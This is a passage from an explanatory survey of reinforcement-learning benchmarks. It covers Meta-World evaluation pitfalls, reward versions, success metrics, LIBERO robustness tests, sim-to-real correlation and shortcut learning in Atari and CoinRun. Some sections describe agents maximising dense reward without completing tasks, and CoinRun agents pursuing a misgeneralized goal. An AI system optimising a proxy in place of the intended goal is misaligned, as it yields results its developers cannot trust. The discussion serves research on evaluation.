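An agent can also raise its average on ML10 without adapting much. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) gives MAML's results for individual tasks. Among the training tasks, MAML opened the door in 80 per cent of attempts but succeeded at reach in only 3 per cent. Reach is the simplest movement in the suite, but the agent has to work out the location of an invisible goal in the air to succeed reliably. A door's position shows roughly where to push or pull. An agent could therefore do well on doors and drawers with a fixed habit and still fail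 at the kind of inference that ML1 tests.

### How much five held-out tasks can show

Each of the five held-out tasks makes up a fifth of the score, so an average of 20 per cent could mean that an agent solved one task and failed the other four completely, or that it occasionally succeeded at all five.

The same MAML experiment shows how uneven the results can be:

| Held-out task in ML10 | MAML's success rate |
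|---|---|
| Door-close | 42% |
| Sweep-into | 20% |
| Drawer-open | 4% |
| Shelf-place | 0% |
| Lever-pull | 0% |
| **Mean** | **13.2%** |

Door-close accounts for nearly two thirds of the total, and without it the mean is 6 per cent. Dropping the highest and lowest results, as an interquartile mean would, gives 8 per cent. The paper plausibly attributes the success on door-close to its similarity to door-open, but door-close may also be easy for any agent that has learned to push things. The experiment doesn't include an agent trained without door-open.

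If these five tasks were a random sample of robot-arm tasks, the standard error of the mean would be about 8 points, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval would run from zero to about 36 per cent. Most papers report much narrower intervals because, as with Atari, they treat the list of tasks as fixed. If each task has 50 goal positions, 10 seeds give 7,500 scored episodes. That is plenty to estimate success on these five tasks, but the extra episodes add no information about success on a different task.

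The tasks weren't a random sample either. All 50 use the same arm, table and physics, and the designers picked training tasks that resemble the held-out ones. This was sensible for a first test, since no method could learn to open doors from practice with pucks alone. But even a high score would support only the narrow claim that an agent can learn tasks closely related to those it has practised. ML45 adds more training tasks but still tests on five.

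The way results are summarized can also affect which method seems better. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) introduced an agent that estimates a task's properties from its experience and updates the estimate exactly at each step. With 10 seeds, it had the highest overall success of the methods compared on both ML10 and ML45. But when the methods were ranked on each ML10 task separately, MAML had a slightly better average rank, 2.25 against 2.50. A large margin on one or two tasks can put a method first overall, especially when there are only five tasks.

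Researchers could learn much more from the existing tasks by rotating which ones are held out. Ten rounds of training, each with a different five tasks held out, would test every task once. The software already lets researchers define their own task sets, so the main obstacle is that ten rounds take ten times as much computing as one.

### What an MT50 score measures

MT50 has no held-out tasks. The agent is trained and scored on the same 50 tasks, with a label identifying the current one. The Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* similarly says that MT1, in which an agent learns a single task, involves no testing of generalisation.

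A program that stored 50 separate policies and used the label to choose between them could score 100 per cent on MT50 and be unable to do a fifty-first task. Yu and colleagues tested an agent built partly this way, with a separate output layer for each task. It scored 88 per cent on MT10, compared with 39.5 per cent for a version with one shared output layer.

MT50 measures whether one network can learn and retain many skills at once. Yu and colleagues found that a learning algorithm could learn each of the 50 tasks to some degree when trained on that task alone, but an agent using the same algorithm with separate output layers reached only 36 per cent success on MT50. McLean and colleagues found that this agent's success falls as the number of tasks grows, and suggest that the network runs out of capacity. Part of the difference in success between set sizes could come from the tasks themselves,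 since McLean and colleagues chose the MT25 tasks by whether agents had solved them.

An MT50 score doesn't measure whether the skills an agent has learned on the 50 tasks would help it with a new one. To measure that, researchers would have to train the agent on some of the tasks and test it on the rest, as in ML45.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

These are some of the highest recent scores. They come from quite different tests, so the table is not a ranking.

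The agent in *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) has a memory that keeps training itself during each episode and also stores a summary of every episode. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents DAMI, which learns by imitation and fine-tunes on a few examples of each new task. *DaCe-DT* (2026) also learns from recordings, while the agent in *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) learns by trial and error from camera images.

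| Task set | Agent | Success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML10, held-out tasks | DAMI | 56.8% | Fine-tuned on examples |
| ML10, held-out tasks | METTA | Over 50% | Trial and error, goal position shown |
| ML45, held-out tasks | METTA | Over 50% | Trial and error, goal position shown |
| ML45, held-out tasks | DAMI | 37.5% | Fine-tuned on examples |
| MT10 | Soft Modularization, rerun by McLean and colleagues | 84.9% | Trial and error |
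| MT50 | DaCe-DT | 88.4% | Near-optimal recordings, one seed |
| MT50 | Mixture-of-World Models | 74.5% | Trial and error, camera images |

ML1 has no single best score, because researchers run it separately on reach, push and pick-place. For MT25 and ML25, McLean and colleagues published only learning curves.

METTA's result on held-out tasks is the most striking, but its agent could see the goal position in ML10 and ML45. The current release hides that position in both sets. An agent that sees both the object and its destination can try moving the object there, which is a good strategy for tasks like shelf-place. Najar and colleagues tested the other methods under the same conditions, so the comparison within their paper is fair, but the figure can't be compared with results from agents that couldn't see the goal.

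DAMI's results show that new tasks remain much harder than training tasks, even with examples to learn from. Its success rate on ML10 was 87.2 per cent on the training tasks and about 30 points lower on new ones. On ML45, it was 79.1 per cent on the training tasks and about 42 points lower on new ones.

Some papers use the name of a standard Meta-World set for a different test. In *MATE* (2026), "ML10" is a set of ten tasks that includes dial-turn and sweep-into, but the standard ML10 reserves sweep-into for testing. Each *MATE* episode uses one of the ten tasks, chosen at random, and the observations include information about the goal. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) trains its agent on MT10 with the goal position hidden, although the standard multi-task sets show it.

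Official descriptions of MT10 and MT50 differ. The Farama Foundation's page lists object and goal positions as fixed, while McLean and colleagues describe them as varying. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) took a setup with fixed goals and randomised their positions, because a policy trained with one goal position may not work with another. An agent that learns MT50 with fixed positions could repeat 50 memorised movements, so equal MT50 scores with fixed and varying positions can represent very different amounts of skill.

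## Rewards, success measures and realism in robotic manipulation

Meta-World's developers replaced its reward functions without clearly recording the change, so two agents with the same success rate may have trained on different rewards. Researchers also define success differently. Both differences affect which method seems best, and whether the result would hold on a real robot is a separate question.

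### How a dense reward guides the arm

Meta-World's dense rewards pay for the steps on the way to a goal, so the arm doesn't have to find the goal by chance.

McLean and colleagues describe the original reward, which the designers wrote for a version of pick-place with a wall in the way. It led the arm through a fixed sequence:

1. Move the gripper above the object and open it.
2. Lower the gripper.
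3. Close the gripper once it is near enough to the object.
4. Lift the object high enough to clear any wall.
5. Move above the goal.
6. Lower the object to the goal.

The designers then removed steps to get rewards for other tasks. For reach, they kept only the reward for moving the hand towards the goal. This approach worked reasonably well for some tasks, but in others an agent could maximise the reward without reaching a high success rate. The reward also depended on whether the gripper had already closed once, so the same position of arm and puck could earn different rewards. That breaks the Markov condition unless the agent can tell what happened earlier.

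The second set has a mostly separate function for each of the 50 tasks. Each function scores several conditions, such as the hand being close to the puck, from just above 0 to 1. If two conditions must both hold, with scores a and b, the function combines them with a formula called the Hamacher product:

combined score = ab / (a + b − ab)

If both conditions are half met, the combined score is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. If the first is fully met, a is 1 and the combined score is b, so the reward depends only on what is left to do. The function multiplies the final result by 10.

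The designers wanted PPO to be able to learn each task separately within 20 million steps. When it couldn't learn a task, they added conditions to that task's reward until it did well enough. PPO reached about 90 per cent success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. This makes the suite practical for comparing multi-task methods.

*Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) suggests what happens without this guidance. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The researchers started with a VLA that had already learned from examples, then trained it on MT50 with a reward only for success. Its average success rate rose from 50 per cent to a peak of 76 per cent, but reached only 19.5 per cent on the ten worst tasks, where rewards were very sparse.

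### What counts as success

An agent can collect a lot of dense reward without finishing the task. Suppose one arm carries the puck to just outside the target and holds it there for 400 steps, earning 7 points a step, so that it fails the task with 2,800 points. Another arm earns 2 points a step for 350 steps, then puts the puck on the target and earns 10 points a step for the remaining 150, which completes the task with a total of 2,200 points.

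This is why Meta-World has a separate yes-or-no test of success. Under the rules in the Farama Foundation's *Evaluation*, an episode counts as a success if the agent passes that test at any point. It still counts if the puck then slides off the other side of the target, or if the gripper drops it a moment after reaching the goal. The standard code stops the episode at the first success, so it doesn't check what happens afterwards.

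Other researchers count differently. *Hierarchical Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Automated Macro-Action Discovery* (2024) uses an average over the episode, which rewards finishing quickly, and notes that earlier papers used the final step or the highest success rate reached during training. The choice matters a great deal for an arm that can't hold on to things. These are three invented episodes of 500 steps:

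| What happens | Success at any point | Success at the last step | Share of steps in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck slides through the goal in 10 steps | Yes | No | 2% |
| Arm reaches the goal halfway and holds the puck there | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Arm holds the puck there from step 50 to step 450, then drops it | Yes | No | 80% |

The last-step rule is the strictest about keeping the object in place, but it scores the third arm no higher than the first. In most practical jobs, a robot should put the object in place and leave it there, so a sensible rule would require success for some minimum time.

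Some other suites set stricter conditions. In the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, a task for a different simulated robot, the arm has to keep the block at the target indefinitely. In one task from ManiSkill3, a large suite of simulated manipulation tasks, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a matching outline. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.push_t* sets the threshold for success at 90 per cent overlap, so the block must also be turned the right way, which a measure of distance to the target alone would not check.

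The time limit also affects success rates. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* reports a test of the hand-written programs that come with Meta-World, one for each of its 50 tasks. With 150 steps per episode, the programs passed 90 per cent success on 42 tasks, and the one for taking an assembled object apart succeeded only half the time. With 200 steps, all 50 passed 90 per cent. An agent tested at 150 steps could score lower on the eight tasks that needed more time because it was slow, even if it had learned the right movement.

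### Two sets of rewards under one name

According to McLean and colleagues, the original conference paper used the first set of rewards and the 2021 revision used the second. At some point the second set replaced the first in the software, and later papers compared results across the two. In pick-place, the first reward starts slightly below zero and peaks at around 1,200 per step, while the second goes from 0 to 10.

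The current release still includes both sets of rewards, and the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* explains how to choose one. It also describes all task rewards as having the same magnitude, a description that fits the second set much better than the first.

Multiplying every reward in a task by 120 would not change which policy is best, but differences in reward size cause problems when one network estimates values for several tasks. Suppose one task gives a reward of 1,200 per step at the goal and another gives 10. With a discount rate of 0.99, the value of staying at the goal is 120,000 in the first task and 1,000 in the second. If the network underestimates both by 10 per cent, its errors are 12,000 and 100. Training usually minimises the squared error, which is 14,400 times as large for the first task. It will therefore mostly adjust the network's shared weights to suit that task,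 even if this makes the estimates for the other one worse.

PopArt addressed the same problem in DMLab-30. McLean and colleagues trained a multi-task agent on Meta-World's MT10 with each set of rewards. The second set led to much lower error in the agent's value estimates and a higher success rate. Every multi-task method they tried did better with the second set.

They think the more even scale is probably the reason, and the PopArt results support this. But the second set of rewards also changed what the agent is rewarded for, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Rescaling the first set task by task, and changing nothing else, would be a cleaner test. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues also conclude that multi-task agents struggle mainly with estimating values, because conflicts between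 tasks mostly affect that part of the agent.

Meta-learning methods were less consistent. MAML did about equally well with either set, while RL² did much worse with the first set, probably because it receives the raw reward as an input.

### Which method is best on MT10?

Three well-known methods share knowledge between tasks. Soft Modularization (Yang et al., 2020) divides the network into modules and uses a second network to control how they are mixed. *PaCo* (Sun et al., 2022) stores several complete sets of network weights and gives each task its own weighted sum of them. MOORE, from *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo, 2023), combines several expert networks and forces them to represent the situation differently.

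McLean and colleagues reran all three on MT10 with both sets of rewards. The numbers are success rates in per cent:

| Method | Published | Rerun, first rewards | Rerun, second rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

The published scores that suggest steady progress from 2020 to 2023 used different rewards, the first set for Soft Modularization and the second for the other two methods. When all three use the same rewards, Soft Modularization, the oldest, scores highest with either set, and MOORE's 17-point lead over it disappears.

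The reward version explains only part of the difference. Because the older results came from different versions of the suite, Sun and colleagues reran Soft Modularization on the newer one. They got 63.0 per cent, a figure the MOORE paper copied into its own comparison. Two teams tested the same method on the second version of the rewards and got results 22 points apart.

Training length and settings could explain a gap of that size. Sun and colleagues stopped after 2 million steps per task, when separate agents for each task averaged 61.9 per cent. With 5 million steps per task, those agents reached about 95 per cent. A ranking at 2 million steps therefore partly reflects how fast the methods learn.

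Missing safeguards may explain PaCo's low score in the rerun. During training, the error on one task can suddenly become enormous and spoil the shared weights. To prevent this, PaCo's inventors leave such a task out of the update and reset its mixing weights. PaCo scored 85.4 per cent with both safeguards, 76.0 with only the first, and 71.6 with neither (with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs). In their appendix, McLean and colleagues say their 73.6 matches the 71.6, so their version probably lacked the safeguards. A full version of PaCo might have done about as well as the other two.

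The rerun also doesn't establish whether Soft Modularization or MOORE is better. Their scores differ by 1.7 points, and MOORE's published result has a standard deviation of 5.6 points over 10 runs, so the standard error for MOORE alone is about 1.8 points. On MT50, McLean and colleagues list MOORE's rerun as 65.3 per cent in one table and 72.0 per cent in another, while Soft Modularization got 65.8 per cent. Depending on which table is right, MOORE is either about level with Soft Modularization or clearly ahead of it.

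The published order is therefore not good evidence that the newer methods are better, but the new order isn't reliable either. McLean and colleagues advise researchers to run older methods themselves instead of copying numbers. The case of Soft Modularization shows that researchers also need to check that they can reproduce the original result, which can be impossible. PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of the updates for different tasks, had a published score of 90 per cent on MT10 but reached only 70.5 per cent in the rerun. This is probably because the original experiments used a version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

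### What the simulated arm leaves out

Even a reliable ranking would apply to a simplified robot. A Meta-World action moves the hand and works the gripper, so the agent never has to decide how to bend the elbow or how much force each motor should apply. The simplification is reasonable, since many real robots have software that handles these details. But it means a Meta-World score doesn't show whether an agent could cope with a joint that reaches its limit or a motor that responds late.

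The suite also has only one arm, the Sawyer. When Joshi, Xu and colleagues rebuilt Meta-World for a faster simulator, they replaced the Sawyer with a Franka Panda, another common research arm, and tuned each task's reward function so that an agent could still solve the task. If the rewards need adjusting for a new arm, a policy trained on the old arm is unlikely to work on the new one unchanged.

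Contact is harder to simulate than free movement. Whether a puck slips out of the gripper depends on friction, the shape of the fingertips and small errors in position, all of which a simulator approximates. An agent that trains for millions of steps in one simulator can learn to rely on how objects behave there.

Meta-World's biggest simplification is probably that the agent receives exact object positions. RLBench, a 2020 suite of simulated arm tasks, provides camera images, and so does LIBERO, which Bo Liu, Yifeng Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023. LIBERO has become the most common test for vision-language-action models, which have to find the objects in the image and follow a written instruction. Many of these models now score above 95 per cent on it.

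### LIBERO scenes with one thing changed

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models after changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates for two of them and for MCF-Proto, a method from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) that describes the robot's movements relative to what it currently sees instead of in fixed room coordinates.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | MCF-Proto |
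|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 66.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 82.1% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 98.3% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 93.3% |

The original scores of OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are 3 points apart, but the gap is 44 when the camera viewpoint changes. Across the ten models, a new viewpoint lowered success by 62 points on average and a new starting pose by 60, compared with 23 for a new background. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without one scored 16.8 per cent when the main camera moved.

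The models seemed to cope fairly well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues tested whether the models used the instructions at all. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and its success fell sharply only on the group with long tasks. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to reach for the original object. Rewording therefore had little effect mostly because the models ignored the instructions.

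Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, attribute the high scores to LIBERO's test tasks, which are the training tasks with differences in object position too small for a person to notice. When they moved the objects further, the scores of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90 per cent on the standard test to 0. A newer model, π0.5, still scored 38 per cent on one group of tasks. In some trials, the researchers removed the object completely, and the model reached for the place where it had been.

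The fall to 0 is hard to compare directly with the layout results in *LIBERO-Plus*, where OpenVLA-OFT kept 77.1 per cent. The two tests used different models, and the *LIBERO-Plus* figure includes scenes where the only change was added distracting objects, which most models handled well. The size of the shift also matters, so a single percentage for "changed layout" means little without the distance. In *LIBERO-PRO*, success collapsed once an object had moved more than 0.2 units, or about 0.4 for π0.5.

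Meta-World's multi-task evaluation reuses the 50 goal positions from training, so an MT10 or MT50 score doesn't test new positions either.

Newer models still have the problem. *LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026) applies each change at three levels of severity. As the camera moved further, the success rate of GR00T-N1.7 fell from 63 to 46 to 29 per cent. Errors in the measured position of the robot's hand reduced it even more, from 59.5 to 33.5 to 16.5 per cent. Meta-World agents always receive that position without error, so they could have a similar weakness that their scores don't show.

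### Simulated and real success rates

Researchers test whether a simulator predicts real performance by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots and comparing their success rates. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. The rates don't have to be equal, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

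*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials from a shared robot evaluation project. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was usually 7 to 14 points below real success, but the comparison between policies still held. The simulator would therefore be useful for choosing a policy, though it would usually underestimate how often that policy works.

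Real results are harder to predict from simulation when tasks need precision. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 once three precision tasks were included. One policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real trials and never in simulation. On an easier task with a bowl and a spoon, it succeeded in 100 per cent of real trials and 80 per cent of simulated ones. The real robot placed the spoon on the first try, while simulated arms could recover through repeated attempts. The researchers conclude that their simulator is adequate for evaluating real robots. That seems fair for the general tasks, but not for tasks like placing the glasses.

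A high correlation can also hide a simulator's failure to pick the better method. Here is an invented example with two methods and two tasks:

| | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, method A | 90% | 80% |
| Easy task, method B | 80% | 90% |
| Hard task, method A | 20% | 10% |
| Hard task, method B | 10% | 20% |

The correlation over the four rows is 0.96, even though the simulator results rank the wrong method first on both tasks. The high correlation reflects only the difference in difficulty between the tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) pools its results in this way, over 16 combinations of method and task, because four methods per task are too few for a stable correlation. It also reports the mean maximum rank violation to check the order of methods within each task.

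*SimFoundry* (2026) explains how that measure works. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, take the largest real difference in success among them, and average these differences over all policies. In the invented example, the result is 10 percentage points for each task. A perfect ranking gives 0, and swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates raises the result only slightly.

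How well simulation predicts real results also depends on what researchers measure. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in simulation and on a real robot, and recorded whether they finished the task and whether they broke safety rules. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for finishing the task and 0.88 for finishing it safely, but only 0.09 for how often the policies broke a rule. One policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and in reality, so the simulator revealed the type of accident but not how often such accidents would happen. All three correlations are rough because they are based on only 12 pairs of results.

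Matching a simulated scene to a real one is laborious, so evidence comparing the two is limited. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a full comparison as too difficult to do accurately and checks only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two models succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both.

These correlations don't involve Meta-World and can't be carried over to it. The policy in *X2Real* had trained without any simulated data, so it couldn't adapt to the simulator's flaws. A Meta-World agent trains entirely in the simulator where it is later tested, and its policy needs exact object positions that a real robot would have to estimate.

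## Shortcuts and altered versions of the same game

Moving a camera or an object caused robot policies that had scored above 90 per cent on the LIBERO benchmark to fail. Atari agents can fail in a similar way, even when the change makes the game easier for a person. In Pong, some agents stop returning the ball if the opponent's paddle stands still, because they rely on its position to locate the ball.

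### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term in 2020, mostly with examples from image recognition. A network trained on images where cows appear only in pastures may learn to use grass as the cue, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Suppose that the opponent's paddle in Pong is always level with the ball. A policy that moves towards the ball's height and one that moves towards the paddle's height then choose the same actions and earn the same return. Scores from the ordinary game cannot distinguish them, however long the test. Training also rewards both policies equally, so the network may learn to use whichever cue it picks up more easily.

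A lower score on an altered game doesn't prove that the agent used a shortcut, because the altered game may just be harder. If Breakout's ball moved twice as fast, people would do worse too. The case for a shortcut is much stronger when the experiment meets these conditions:

1. A policy that did the original task properly would still work in the altered game, without learning anything new.
2. An agent trained on the altered game from the start does well, so the game is not too hard for that kind of agent.
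3. The alteration affects only the suspected cue, and a change of similar size elsewhere on the screen does much less damage.

Few experiments check all of these. Without the last check, a drop in score shows that the policy is brittle but not what it relied on.

Some shortcuts concern the agent's goal instead of its perception. In CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, the coin is normally at the far right of each level. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned the wrong goal, and the training score couldn't reveal this because reaching the end of the level had also meant reaching the coin.

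### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, even after hitting it back. In an invented rally, the opponent returns the ball from 50 pixels below the top of the screen, and the ball moves down another 80 pixels as it crosses. In the ordinary game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball down to about 130, so an agent that copies the paddle's height ends up in the right place. If the opponent instead stays where it hit the ball, the agent waits at 50 and misses by 80 pixels.

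*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) is an early report of this. It describes a small network trained on a home-made version of Pong against an opponent that constantly tracked the ball. Against a person, or against an opponent that moved only when the ball was coming towards it, the agent did no better than random play.

The same project shows that a seemingly easier game can be harder for an agent to learn. An agent trained from the start against an opponent that rests half the time couldn't get above 15 points in 10,000 rounds of training. This opponent's movements reveal less about the ball, which is only 2 pixels wide in this version and probably harder for a network to pick out than a paddle. A person can see the ball easily and doesn't need the opponent's movements to find it.

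Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the problem in the real Atari game. They describe it as previously unknown, apparently unaware of the 2021 result. They trained PPO agents on the screen image for 20 million frames, with three seeds, and tested them on two altered versions. One makes the opponent invisible, though it still plays, and the other, LazyEnemy, makes the opponent stop moving after it returns the ball. With the opponent hidden, an agent that had scored highly in the ordinary game failed even to catch the ball.

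Importance maps, a standard diagnostic tool, had not revealed the Pong agent's shortcut. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, and they had suggested sensible reasons for the agent's moves. A map can show that the opponent's paddle matters but not why, and a good player might also look at the opponent to decide where to aim.

As a remedy, Delfosse and colleagues propose an agent whose reasoning people can read and edit. It receives a list of objects, calculates relations between them (such as distance and speed), and chooses its action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those relations. Someone who knows Pong can delete the distance between the two paddles from the relations the agent uses. The agent then has to use the ball, and its play no longer collapses when the opponent behaves differently. On nine Atari games, these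 agents scored about as well as or better than agents that learned from pixels.

The method works well once someone has found the shortcut. Giving the agent a list of objects doesn't remove the shortcut by itself, since the list also includes the opponent's position. In a game with dozens of objects, people may struggle to tell which relation to delete.

### Game modes and generated levels

Researchers had begun testing Atari agents on altered games several years earlier, using variations that came with the cartridges. Many Atari games have one switch for the game mode and another for difficulty. The Arcade Learning Environment supports 414 combinations of these settings, called flavours, across 48 games. Like the games themselves, the flavours are free of experimenters' bias.

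Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default flavour of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on other flavours with no further training (a zero-shot test). For comparison, they trained new agents directly on each of those flavours for the same number of frames. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Flavour | Trained on the default | Trained on this flavour |
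|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, the same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, vehicles switch between two speeds | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| H.E.R.O., starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| H.E.R.O., starting at level 10 | 34 | 326 |
| Breakout, bricks invisible until hit | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, shields move from side to side | 259 | 754 |
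| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider ship | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, aliens invisible until hit | 179 | 518 |

The second column helps show whether an agent failed because it was brittle or because the variant was hard. On the second Freeway flavour, even an agent trained on that flavour scored nothing, so the zero-shot failure is very weak evidence of brittleness. Starting H.E.R.O. at level 5 puts the agent in mazes it has never seen, which tests new skill more than reliance on a shortcut.

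Moving shields in Space Invaders are a much better test. An agent trained on that flavour averaged 754, at least as good as the 687 that Machado and colleagues reported for DQN on the ordinary game after the same amount of training, so the flavour is no harder to learn. Yet an agent transferred from the ordinary game scored only 259. With a wider ship as well, it scored 140, slightly below what random play scores in the ordinary game. DQN must have come to depend on something about the fixed shields, though the experiment doesn't show what.

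Farebrother and colleagues point out that one simple policy, going up while avoiding cars, should work in every flavour of Freeway, but that DQN doesn't seem to learn it. They also tried regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout does this by randomly switching off some of the network's units during training, and another form penalises large weights. Networks trained this way needed considerably less practice to learn a new flavour when they started from their old weights. Standard meta-learning methods, including MAML, gave no positive results on these games.

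Atari games have fewer than nine flavours each on average, too few to train on some and test on many others. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this limit with Procgen, a 2020 suite of 16 games that generate their own levels. An agent trains on a fixed number of levels and then plays new ones from the same generator. Agents trained on only a few hundred levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and in some games agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

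Procgen is good at exposing agents that memorise levels, but not agents that rely on a cue that holds in every level. If the level generator for CoinRun, one of its games, always puts the coin on the right, an agent that runs right and ignores the coin will pass the test on new levels too. To catch such an agent, someone has to suspect the cue and deliberately make levels where it doesn't hold.

### Editing the console's memory

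HackAtari does this for the original Atari games. One of the console's 128 bytes of memory may hold the height of a paddle and another the number of lives. HackAtari overwrites chosen bytes while the game runs. For LazyEnemy, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Read the ball's position and work out which way it is travelling.
2. If it is moving away from the opponent, write the opponent's last position back into memory.
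3. Let the emulator continue. It draws the paddle in its old place, and the rest of the game runs as usual.

The software can therefore change a game without its source code, which isn't available for most Atari games. But it can only change what is in memory. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo while monkeys throw coconuts. HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions aren't stored in the 128 bytes of memory.

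*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used HackAtari to test agents on simplified games. Most earlier robustness tests had made the task harder, but people also do worse on harder tasks, so a lower score doesn't distinguish an agent from a person. If an agent does worse on an easier game, difficulty is no longer an obvious explanation.

The main comparison covers 17 games. The researchers trained several standard agents on screen images from the ordinary games, and trained others on objects instead of pixels. They then tested the agents on the variations without further training. IMPALA, the most robust image-based agent, still lost more than half of its performance on 10 games. The object-based agents lost less.

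Part of the object-based agents' advantage comes from their input. If a variation changes only the colour of a car, a list of positions stays the same, so the change can't confuse the agent. This helps anyone who can supply such a list, but it doesn't show that these agents understand the game better, and in Pong they can still follow the wrong paddle.

### The study with people

The researchers also asked people to play the ordinary and simplified versions of 15 games. They did better in the simplified version of 13 games. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study and the analysis used 128 of them, but the main text also gives the group size as 134.

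The result depends on how one measures a change in performance. Delfosse and colleagues, who use the same measure for JAXtari, define it as

performance change = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

where S is the player's score, R is the score of random play, and the labels stand for the modified and original games. A value of −0.5 means that the player lost half of its lead over random play.

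A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, in a game to 21. IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6 in the modified game, while the human average rose from −15 to −12. If random play loses 21–0 in both versions, IMPALA's lead over it falls by 10 per cent, from 30 to 27, and the human lead rises by 50 per cent, from 6 to 9. These percentages make the people look far more adaptable, but both scores moved by 3 points, and the people were losing heavily in both versions while IMPALA was winning.

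Pong, the most famous example of a shortcut, was not one of IMPALA's worst games. This doesn't contradict the 2024 experiment, which used PPO and different training. It suggests that how much an agent relies on the opponent's paddle varies with the learning method, and that the claim "Pong agents follow the opponent" is too general.

The measure can also be negative when the agent's score hasn't fallen. Suppose an agent scores 20 in both versions, but random play rises from 0 to 10 because the game has become easier. The agent's lead falls from 20 to 10, and the formula gives −50 per cent. A good player should benefit from an easier game, unless it is already close to the game's maximum score. The 2025 paper also publishes the raw scores, so readers can check for this.

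### Rebuilding the games: JAXtari

Delfosse and colleagues later rewrote 45 of the games as ordinary program code in JAXtari, so researchers can change any rule directly. They can move Kangaroo's ladders, turn a bonus into a penalty or replace a picture, often in a few lines of code.

The software can change a game in two ways. An internal modification replaces part of the game, such as an enemy's speed or a collision rule, before the game starts. A post-step modification keeps the normal rules but adjusts the result after each step, for instance by moving an object back to where it was. Researchers can combine several changes in one test.

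A rewritten game is only useful if it plays like the original. The team used language models for much of the checking. One model extracted a list of rules from the documentation and the original manuals, and a second compared the new code with that list to find missing rules and undocumented behaviour. People then played both versions side by side. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo from ice blocks, and reversing the direction of an ice floe normally removes one block. The second model found that the new code removes no block once the igloo is complete. The original game does the same, although this looked like a mistake in the new code.

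As a last check, the team trained PPO on both versions of 15 games. The learning curves were broadly similar, and agents found the same odd strategies in both, including in Kangaroo. But Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained in one version can't simply play the other, because small differences in timing or random numbers, which a person would hardly notice, are enough to disrupt it. This is strong evidence that the agents are brittle, but not that they mistook a cue, such as the exact timing of a collision, for the task.

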